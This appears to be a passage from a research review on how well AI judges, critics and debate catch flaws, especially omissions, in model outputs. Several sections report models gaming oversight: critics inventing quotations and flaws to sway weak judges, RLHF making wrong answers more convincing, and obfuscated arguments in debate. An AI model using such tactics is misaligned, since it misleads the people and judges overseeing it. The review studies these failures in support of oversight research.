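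In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, judges accepted 90–97% of the incorrect steps that most models had made naturally. In a separate test, judges labelled up to about a third of planted conceptual errors as errors, without false alarms. The difference seems to come from the judging procedure rather than the origin of the errors, because the procedure that accepted so many natural errors was also no better than chance at detecting planted ones.

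### Asking how bad the worst gap is

A small test avoids the question of whether any error exists by using proofs from withdrawn conference submissions that reviewers had already assessed. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) were building a detector of AI-written mathematics and tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could tell correct proofs from incorrect ones. They used 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct.

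The prompt states that every proof has a problem and has the judge estimate how much work the repair would take. The judge rechecks the proof line by line, lists every imperfection, attempts a repair, and scores only the worst problem from 0 to 10. If it concludes that a gap needs one extra line, it has to write that line. If it concludes that the theorem is false, it has to give or outline a counterexample to the theorem itself. A score of 5 means the proof has a real hole and needs a new argument.

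GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores of 5 or higher to 12 of the 17 flawed proofs, a detection rate of 71%, and to 2 of the 13 controls, a false-alarm rate of 15%. A flawed proof scored higher than a control 81% of the time. So the judge was distinguishing flawed proofs from controls, not just following an instruction to be suspicious. Because the prompt asks about severity, the judge can find a problem in every proof without rejecting every proof.

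The sample is too small to say how well this would work elsewhere. The 95% interval is 47% to 87% for detections and 4% to 42% for false alarms. Huang and colleagues didn't try a neutral prompt on the same proofs, so the effect of assuming a problem is unknown. The prompt may also make omissions harder to flag, because the judge must support every alleged defect with an exact quote from the proof, and for a missing step it can only quote a nearby line.

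### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

The most direct evidence on human reviewers comes from physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians work through a simulated inbox in which four drafts contained planted flaws, some of them factual errors and others omissions that could harm the patient. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught both kinds at about the same rate, and conclude that the asymmetry appears to be characteristic of machine judges rather than of reviewing in general.

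The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Twenty physicians each reviewed four flawed drafts, which gave only 80 chances to catch a flaw, too few to rule out a 20-percentage-point difference between the detection rates for added errors and omissions. Most of the physicians missed each flaw, and they sent more than a third of the flawed drafts without any edits. Someone who hardly reads a draft will miss both kinds of flaw equally often, so equal detection rates would be much better evidence if they were high.

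The physicians also had an advantage, especially in spotting omissions, because they answer such messages themselves and could compare the draft with the reply they would have written. A physician who would always tell a patient with certain symptoms to seek urgent care can check whether the draft does the same.

Experts also miss planted flaws in scientific papers. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in papers, cites controlled studies in which reviewers overlooked major errors and still recommended acceptance. In one example, *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent papers with nine major planted errors to more than 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine in the first paper. Many may have stopped after finding enough to reject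 it, which is sensible for a reviewer but lowers the detection rate.

### How people and animals handle absence

Psychologists have studied absence in much simpler tasks, where they can control what differs between conditions. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to distinguish two displays that were identical except for one small feature. The pigeons learned to peck only at the display with the feature when food followed that display, but most kept pecking at both when food followed the other one. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

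People also find it harder to learn from what is missing than from what is present. In *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*, Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) asked students to work out what made some patterns "good". The students found the rule much more easily when a particular symbol appeared in the good patterns than when it was missing from them. Both versions contain the same information, so the difficulty lies in thinking of an absence as what matters. The judge has a similar problem when working out what a note should contain.

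A missing feature is still harder to find than a present one, even when people know exactly what they are looking for. In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) had people search for a circle with a line through it among plain circles, or for a plain circle among circles with lines. People found the circle with the line almost as quickly among many circles as among few. They took longer to find the plain circle as more circles were added, as if they had to inspect the circles one by one. Inspecting items individually takes more work, but it lets people find what is missing, much as judges find more omissions when they check each listed fact.

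An experiment on incomplete lists is closer to reviewing. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be responsible. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to its category for all other problems. Another group saw a diagram without several of the main causes. They should have assigned about 47% to the "other" category to account for the missing causes, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

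Rarity causes a different kind of miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found that this increase occurred mostly because people raised their threshold for reporting a target, while their ability to recognise one changed little. This shift matches the leniency explanation and applies to added objects as much as to missing ones.

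A high error rate may make human reviewers look better in experiments than they are at work. About 62% of GPT-4's answers in Kamoi and colleagues' set contained an error, so their experts had more reason to stay alert than a doctor signing notes that are usually fine. Human reviewers can become complacent over a long shift. A model that judges each output in a separate request isn't affected by earlier outputs in this way, although its training may have given it a similar bias toward judging work as sound.

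### Whether the omission gap is peculiar to machines

The gap probably isn't unique to machines, though it may be larger in them. Pigeons, students and mechanics all had particular difficulty with absence, and none of them has a transformer's attention mechanism. The gap could therefore have a general cause, such as having to think of the missing thing first, rather than a defect specific to language models. Biro and colleagues' result is the main evidence against this, but it's too weak to outweigh the rest.

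The psychological experiments have their own limits as evidence about reviewing, because looking for a plain circle is very different from checking a clinical note against a transcript. Nobody knows how large the human gap would be when checking notes. The published audits of AI scribes show that people can find omissions when they search for them systematically, but they don't measure what share people miss.

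Comparing detection rates from different studies can't fill this gap. GPT-5.5 caught 71% of the errors in Litvak's study, while the medical journal's reviewers caught less than a third of those in Schroter and colleagues' study. This doesn't show that models review better than people, because the papers, the errors, the time available and the number of comments all differed. Kamoi and colleagues did test people and models on the same answers, but they didn't report omissions separately. Two other studies separated omissions from factual errors, but Biro and colleagues tested only people, and Fox and colleagues tested only models as judges.

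Comparing clinicians with the models directly would be fairly easy, since Fox and colleagues have published their pairs of notes. Clinicians could read the same transcripts and single notes as the models and answer the same open question about errors and omissions. They could also score sound notes, so that researchers could match false-alarm rates. If the clinicians caught omissions nearly as often as added errors, the gap would be specific to the models. If they also missed many more omissions than added errors, and improved when they had to check each fact, then checking each fact would be as useful to the people supervising the models as it was to the models.

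## Critics and debaters who point the judge to a flaw

People and AI judges both overlook flaws that nobody has pointed out to them. The main proposal in scalable oversight for using the asymmetry is to have another model, a critic, search an output and describe any flaw it finds, so that the judge only has to check whether that flaw is real. For example, if a critic writes that a clinical note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, the judge can do a presence check, which means checking whether the note mentions the allergy, without having to work out what the note should contain.

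### Help for people who look for flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, start from the premise that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. They trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. One summary said a story about a quiet king was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader might not think of this unprompted, but can confirm it from the name "Minecraft Steve" in the story.

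Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People worked either alone or with eight critiques by the model, and some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had planted. They found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% with the critiques. The share of their objections that were valid hardly changed (73% alone, 71% with help). But they wrote more objections with help, so the number of mistaken ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary as calculated from the published figures.

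Most of the model's critiques pointed out something a summary had left out, and its help increased this kind of objection more than any other. Critics can therefore name omissions, at least when they have the source text and a stated topic. However, most of the additional flaws people found were minor.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help a judge only with flaws it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models can state the flaws they detect. They trained one model to answer questions, estimate whether an answer was flawed, and write critiques. The model then wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers compared two ways of choosing between them. One took the answer the model rated less likely to be flawed. The other had the model criticise both answers, had people assess the critiques, and took the answer with the less serious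 valid critique. If choosing by the model's ratings gives better answers than choosing by its critiques, the ratings contain information that the critiques lack.

Choosing answers by rating worked better for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while choosing by critique worked better for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models, so there was no sign that larger models would close it.

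The gap on summaries may overstate how many flaws the model had noticed. For example, the model might have recognised the style of a writer whose summaries often drew criticism, without detecting anything wrong. The test also favours critiques in one respect, because a model can suggest a flaw it has little confidence in and people will reject the suggestion if it is wrong.

A newer experiment at Google DeepMind found that convincing a judge is harder than detecting an error. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics solutions with known answers. When they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing a weaker model of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn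 or its verdicts too noisy. A critic may detect a flaw and still fail to convince the judge, and better wording alone may not solve the problem.

### Refuting a false claim

Debate extends the same idea by letting the other side answer the critic. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a version in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

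The replies matter because a critique can itself be flawed. In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

Irving and colleagues use logical notation to show what an opponent adds. Let H be the judge's verdict, q the question and x the answer. Without an opponent, a model succeeds if ∃x. H(q, x), meaning that there is some answer the judge accepts. With an opponent, it succeeds only if ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), meaning that there is some answer the judge still accepts after any objection y. A claim that an output is complete also has this form, because it means that nobody could name a missing required item.

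Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can locate an omission. Suppose one model, Alice, says there are 171 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She also has to give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 171, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They then split that half in the same way, and after ten splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and check whether that number is prime.

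This works because the disputed total can be split into parts and Bob can tell which half contains the error. A clinical note has no such total, so Bob would have to think of the missing fact himself. The theoretical results also assume perfect play by both sides, and Irving and colleagues call them analogies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that on questions such as where to eat or which immigration policy is better, misleading arguments may let a convincing lie beat the correct answer.

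### CriticGPT

OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes the training of CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and these ratings supplied the reward for training CriticGPT.

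Planting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because the raters knew what a good critique should mention. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the raters agreed with each other less and the critics were worse.

One of CriticGPT's critiques shows that confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding it. A program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir", and it tested whether a file's path began with "/safedir". The critique was that a user could get around the test by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm this at once, since "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

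CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge of particular software libraries.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for natural bugs, compared with more than 80% for planted bugs. Part of this difference may be because the researchers collected natural bugs that a person had already noticed, which were easier for people to find. CriticGPT had also trained mostly on planted bugs.

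CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest score, which was the predicted human rating plus a bonus for each passage of code the critique commented on. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which found more real bugs but also reported more false ones, so the bonus works much like a flag threshold. The researchers couldn't say which bonus was best for training other models, because they would have had to repeat the whole training process to test each setting.

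Teams of people and CriticGPT struck a better balance between finding bugs and avoiding invented problems. Contractors started with the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but less often added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by contractors working alone. This is good evidence for the proposed division of labour, in which the model finds most of the bugs and people remove some of its mistakes.

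McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that low. The comparison doesn't show how much the critiques helped people see flaws, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse to begin with.

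The programs in these tests were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that are spread across many lines and hard to explain. For such bugs, checking a critique may take almost as much work as finding the bug.

### Rejecting a solution for the right reason

A critic can reject a flawed solution and still describe the wrong flaw, just as DeLucia and colleagues' judges often cited different omissions than the clinicians did. A supervisor who checks the critique will find it false and may accept the solution after all. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, therefore measured the two abilities separately. They collected long solutions in several fields, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones, and asked eight models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it.

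The table shows the best result by any model. The last column gives the share of errors that the comparison group named correctly.

| Material | Verdict on the solution (F1) | Error named correctly | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with a correct solution) |
| Questions based on theorems | 0.872 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with a correct solution) |
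| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.936 | 81.9% | 84.6% (three clinicians) |
| Arguments about whether programs work | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | not tested | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |

The two middle columns are not directly comparable. The F1 scores treat correct solutions as the positive cases, so they partly measure how well a model confirms good work. The share of errors named is a strict detection rate that covers only flawed solutions and counts a flag only if the reason is right. It also relies on a Claude model to judge whether two descriptions refer to the same error. Even when o3 was given a correct solution alongside the flawed one and told which was which, its description of the first error in a science solution matched the expert's only 78.5% of the time.

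GPT-4o's verdicts on the science solutions were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was noticeably worse at naming the errors. A supervisor who compared these critics by their verdicts alone would have missed that difference.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to checking critics. Each argument in that row has the right conclusion about whether a program worked but faulty reasons for it. The best model found the fault in 40.1% of these arguments. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and people often overlooked subtle errors when an argument reached the right conclusion. Someone who checks a critique faces the same difficulty, because the critic may be right that a solution is flawed but wrong about why. The experts themselves scored only 26.4%, though, so some of these errors may be open to dispute.

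### Training critics and checking their claims

Rewarding a critic only for correct verdicts gives it no incentive to describe flaws accurately. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports this problem in a model trained to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 minus the distance between the model's score and an expert's, so the model could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving it the right score and inventing the flaw.

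To discourage the critic from inventing flaws, the researchers added a second model, called a meta-verifier, which checks whether the alleged errors exist and justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of critiques and multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw reduced the reward or eliminated it. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the improvement may reflect the critic learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

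*ScalePRM* (2025) also uses a second model to review a critic's work. It prompts this model to consider how it would check each step without looking at the critic's answer, and cautions that a critic may label a step correctly but explain it wrongly, the problem Recchia and colleagues found hard to detect.

Critics can also learn to give useful feedback without getting better at recognising errors. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained critics to give feedback that another model used to revise its answers. The feedback became more helpful, but the critics' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged behind, and training sometimes collapsed. Training in two stages improved both abilities.

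*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques by weaker models can improve a stronger model's answers, depending on the critiques' quality. The stronger model reads these critiques and may be able to ignore bad advice. In scalable oversight, the judge reading the critiques is usually the weaker party, so this result doesn't show that a weak judge can use critiques safely.

Critics may be particularly useful when there are too many criteria to check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to look for the most likely failure in an open-ended answer, so the system doesn't have to verify every possible criterion. This reduces the checking needed, but the result depends even more on the critic identifying the right failure.

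### Debate with current models

In many earlier debate experiments, the judge couldn't see the text that the question was about, so debaters could help just by quoting it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its answers. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

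Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for right and wrong answers. They also examined samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debating model / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
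| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic therefore made the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. The gain for the first pair is less certain, because it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

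In the two pairs that didn't improve, the judges often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. The critics in these pairs were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critics help only if they are better than the judge and the judge checks what they say. Both conditions held in three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

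One critique was enough, as further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the extra rounds in 94–99% of cases. In the successful pairs, the judges came within about three points of the critic's own score, so their checking added little to the critic's accuracy. Checking would matter more with a critic that was trying to mislead the judge, but training had not rewarded these critics for winning.

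Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debaters who had to defend false claims. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of factual questions about little-known technologies. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when the judges heard from only one model, which might be arguing for either side.

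The human judges still weren't very accurate. With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people probably took part in this condition, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but the result doesn't show that people could reliably pick the true side.

Results for AI judges were mixed. When the judges weren't told to start from a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues tested beliefs about facts, so their results don't show how well debate exposes a flaw in a long document.

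Some evidence supports the idea that truth has an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when they argued for what they believed. But the judges rated arguments against the debaters' own beliefs as clearer and more relevant, and when debaters took turns, judges favoured whoever spoke second. The questions were also subjective, so a debater's belief was not necessarily the truth.

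### When the judge believes the critic

A judge as agreeable as those in Jain and colleagues' test could also accept flaws that a critic invented, so the system would miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms. Kenton and colleagues observed this when they trained a critic against a model that solved mathematics problems. The critic's reward increased as a weaker judge rejected the solution more often, even if the solution was right.

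In early trials without a length limit, the critic soon won almost every case by writing long critiques. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward outweighed the instruction, and late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily persuaded.

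Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the critic from dominating. The critic then did more good than harm, and the standard judge remained better at recognising wrong answers than it was in training without a critic. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Letting the solver reply also helped the weakened judge, which returned to the mathematical details and gave more accurate verdicts. This supports the original case for debate, in which each objection can be challenged. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing, perhaps because their critics had not learned to invent objections. But the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its replies.

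Some invented flaws are easy to catch without a better judge. A program can check whether a passage quoted by a critic appears in the solution, and people can filter out some false critiques, as the contractors who worked with CriticGPT did. These checks don't help much when the objection is a matter of judgement.

### What a critic's silence is worth

According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original case for debate also assumed that a judge could treat one debater's inability to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position. This inference fails if a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They have designed forms of debate that avoid it in theory, but the theory assumes debaters far more predictable than today's models.

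Ordinary silence is weak evidence too, because critics miss many flaws. Let p be the share of outputs that are flawed, and d the share of flawed outputs in which the critic finds a flaw that the judge confirms. If the judge dismisses every false objection, then:

share of accepted outputs that are flawed = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 7.5% were flawed. Even a critic that exposes 45% of the flawed outputs would still leave 4.3% of accepted outputs flawed. The share would be higher in practice, because a real judge would dismiss some true objections and accept some false ones.

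A proof that survives many attempts to find an error is more likely to be valid, and DeepSeekMath-V2 relies on this. But repeated searches don't help with flaws that the critic can never find. If a critic could never find about 26% of flaws, the size of the blind spot shared by Jain and colleagues' 14 judges, about 2.1% of accepted outputs would still be flawed even after unlimited searches.

Training critics on proofs labelled correct because no error was found could make their blind spots permanent. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeekMath-V2 replaced human labels with automatic ones. It generated several critiques of each proof, had the meta-verifier check the alleged errors, and labelled the proof fully correct if no error survived. If every critique missed a proof's flaw, the label would teach the next critic that such proofs are sound. DeepSeekMath-V2 reports that the automatic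 labels agreed well with experts' judgements, so such mislabelling was probably uncommon in competition mathematics, where experts can usually recognise a flawed proof.

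## Training on verdicts, panels of judges and corrected scores

Developers often use an AI judge's verdicts to decide which outputs to keep, publish or use for training, as with DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labels. If the judge catches some kinds of flaw better than others, the flaws that remain will mostly be the kinds it is bad at catching.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 100 outputs, of which 80 are sound, 10 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a subtle one. The judge catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 25% of the subtle ones, and wrongly flags 4% of the sound outputs. The developer discards every output the judge flags.

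| | Before filtering | Accepted | Share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 76.8 | 90.0% |
| Conspicuous flaw | 10 | 1.0 | 1.2% |
| Subtle flaw | 10 | 7.5 | 8.8% |
| Total | 100 | 85.3 | 100% |

The filter halves the share of flawed outputs, from 20% to 10%, but it removes mostly conspicuous flaws. These fall from 10% of outputs to about 1%, while subtle flaws fall only from 10% to 8.8%. As a result, subtle flaws rise from half of all flaws to about 88%. Someone who spot-checks the accepted outputs and notices only conspicuous flaws may assume that the subtle ones have fallen as much.

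### Rewarding outputs that pass

Reinforcement learning applies a filter like this repeatedly. The model writes several outputs for each request, and the judge's verdicts serve as rewards. Training makes the accepted kinds of output more likely, so the model writes more of them in the next round.

This doesn't automatically make subtle flaws more common. In the example, the judge accepts 96% of sound outputs and 75% of subtly flawed ones, so the reward still favours sound work. Subtle flaws become more common if the model rarely produces sound work, because flawed outputs then earn most of the rewards. They also become more common if the flaw makes an output more appealing to the judge, as when a summary reads better without an awkward qualification. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training first amplifies the flaw with the highest product of how often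 the model produces it and how often the judge accepts it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with automatic rewards meant to imitate human approval. Human judges had three minutes to assess an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to assess a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in two question-answering setups, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

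These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, the result no longer supported the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people. But Wen and colleagues' numbers are weak evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

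### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the effect with AI judges. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected, and used the correct answers only to check the results.

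On 1,319 new questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. To find out whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou took 128 of the questions and used the original, untrained model to judge the answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so its detection rate fell from 35% to 11%. The number of wrong answers barely changed. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

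A control run supports the conclusion that the judge's rewards widened the gap between acceptance and accuracy. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap did not grow, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

Choosing among finished outputs can have a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and kept the one its judge preferred. Compared with picking a program at random, this raised the judge's acceptance rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

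The main experiment was an extreme case, because Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the models from reasoning before they answered. When a model could reason, about 84% of its answers were correct before training, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 points after training. The excess can never be larger than the share of wrong answers. The results also varied between runs. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, three of five runs showed the inflation.

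Changing the judge's procedure prevented most of the harm. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. When it was only told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, so it could have found most of the errors without the change, as the search explanation would predict. Zhou also trained models with a stricter version of this judge, which solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. The stricter judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

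This remedy needs a judge that can do the task and a correct answer that a program can match against. A clinical note has no single correct wording. The closest equivalent to a correct answer is the fact list in Fox and colleagues' pipeline, but nobody has tested whether it would work reliably as a training reward.

### Which errors spread to new tasks

A wrong verdict does the most damage if it affects how the model handles tasks it never trained on. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models could answer a short factual question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

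When a judge rewarded wrong answers during training, the effect was mostly limited to the training questions. On those questions, the judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

Doubts about a whole category of question did spread. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had previously known, including the capital of the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so it hadn't forgotten them. In another experiment, reversing only those 12 verdicts, out of 750 training questions, raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

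These were false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show directly that missed flaws spread in the same way. Yue and Vance also found that the effect of rewarding a particular form of answer carries over to new questions. Training with a judge that favoured long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. This may explain why Zhou's models became more convincing on new questions, since their answers included a short explanation that could be written persuasively, while the answers in Yue and Vance's experiment were only a few words long. An omission that recurs across one kind of output, such as allergies missing from clinical notes, is more like a category than a single wrong fact, so it would probably spread too.

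Studies of how much judge errors matter in training seem to contradict each other because they examine different kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce an error that earns a reward. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they cite, a model trained with the wrong reward on 40% of its questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% for a model trained with correct rewards.

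Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with deliberate, consistent errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Depending on the error, training slowed down, stopped improving or collapsed, and the checker's error rates at the start did not predict which would happen. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% in one of these runs, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors.

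But some patterned errors have limited effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without harming accuracy on other problems, apparently because the model had no consistent way to exploit the gaps in the tests. Chen and colleagues' word-list experiment is an intermediate case, in which model-written answer keys lowered the trained model's accuracy.

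A judge tends to miss the same kinds of subtle flaws each time, so its misses are not random errors. Whether training spreads these flaws depends on how easily the model can produce them, which nobody has measured for omissions. Gupta and Joshi note that in medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of newly credited criteria that the output did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge. There was no such trend under a strong judge.

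*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards well. It compares cheap judges with leading models, whose verdicts it treats as correct, and acknowledges that this can't rule out biases that all the judges share. If the cheap judge and the leading models miss the same omissions, the trained model will keep making them and still score well.

### Panels of judges

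One remedy is to use several judges, so that one catches what another misses. Jain and colleagues' minority veto uses this approach, but a panel can add less when its judges tend to make the same errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

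effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With k = 9 judges and r = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

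Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli chose a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, so a judge could be counted as wrong for siding with a large minority.

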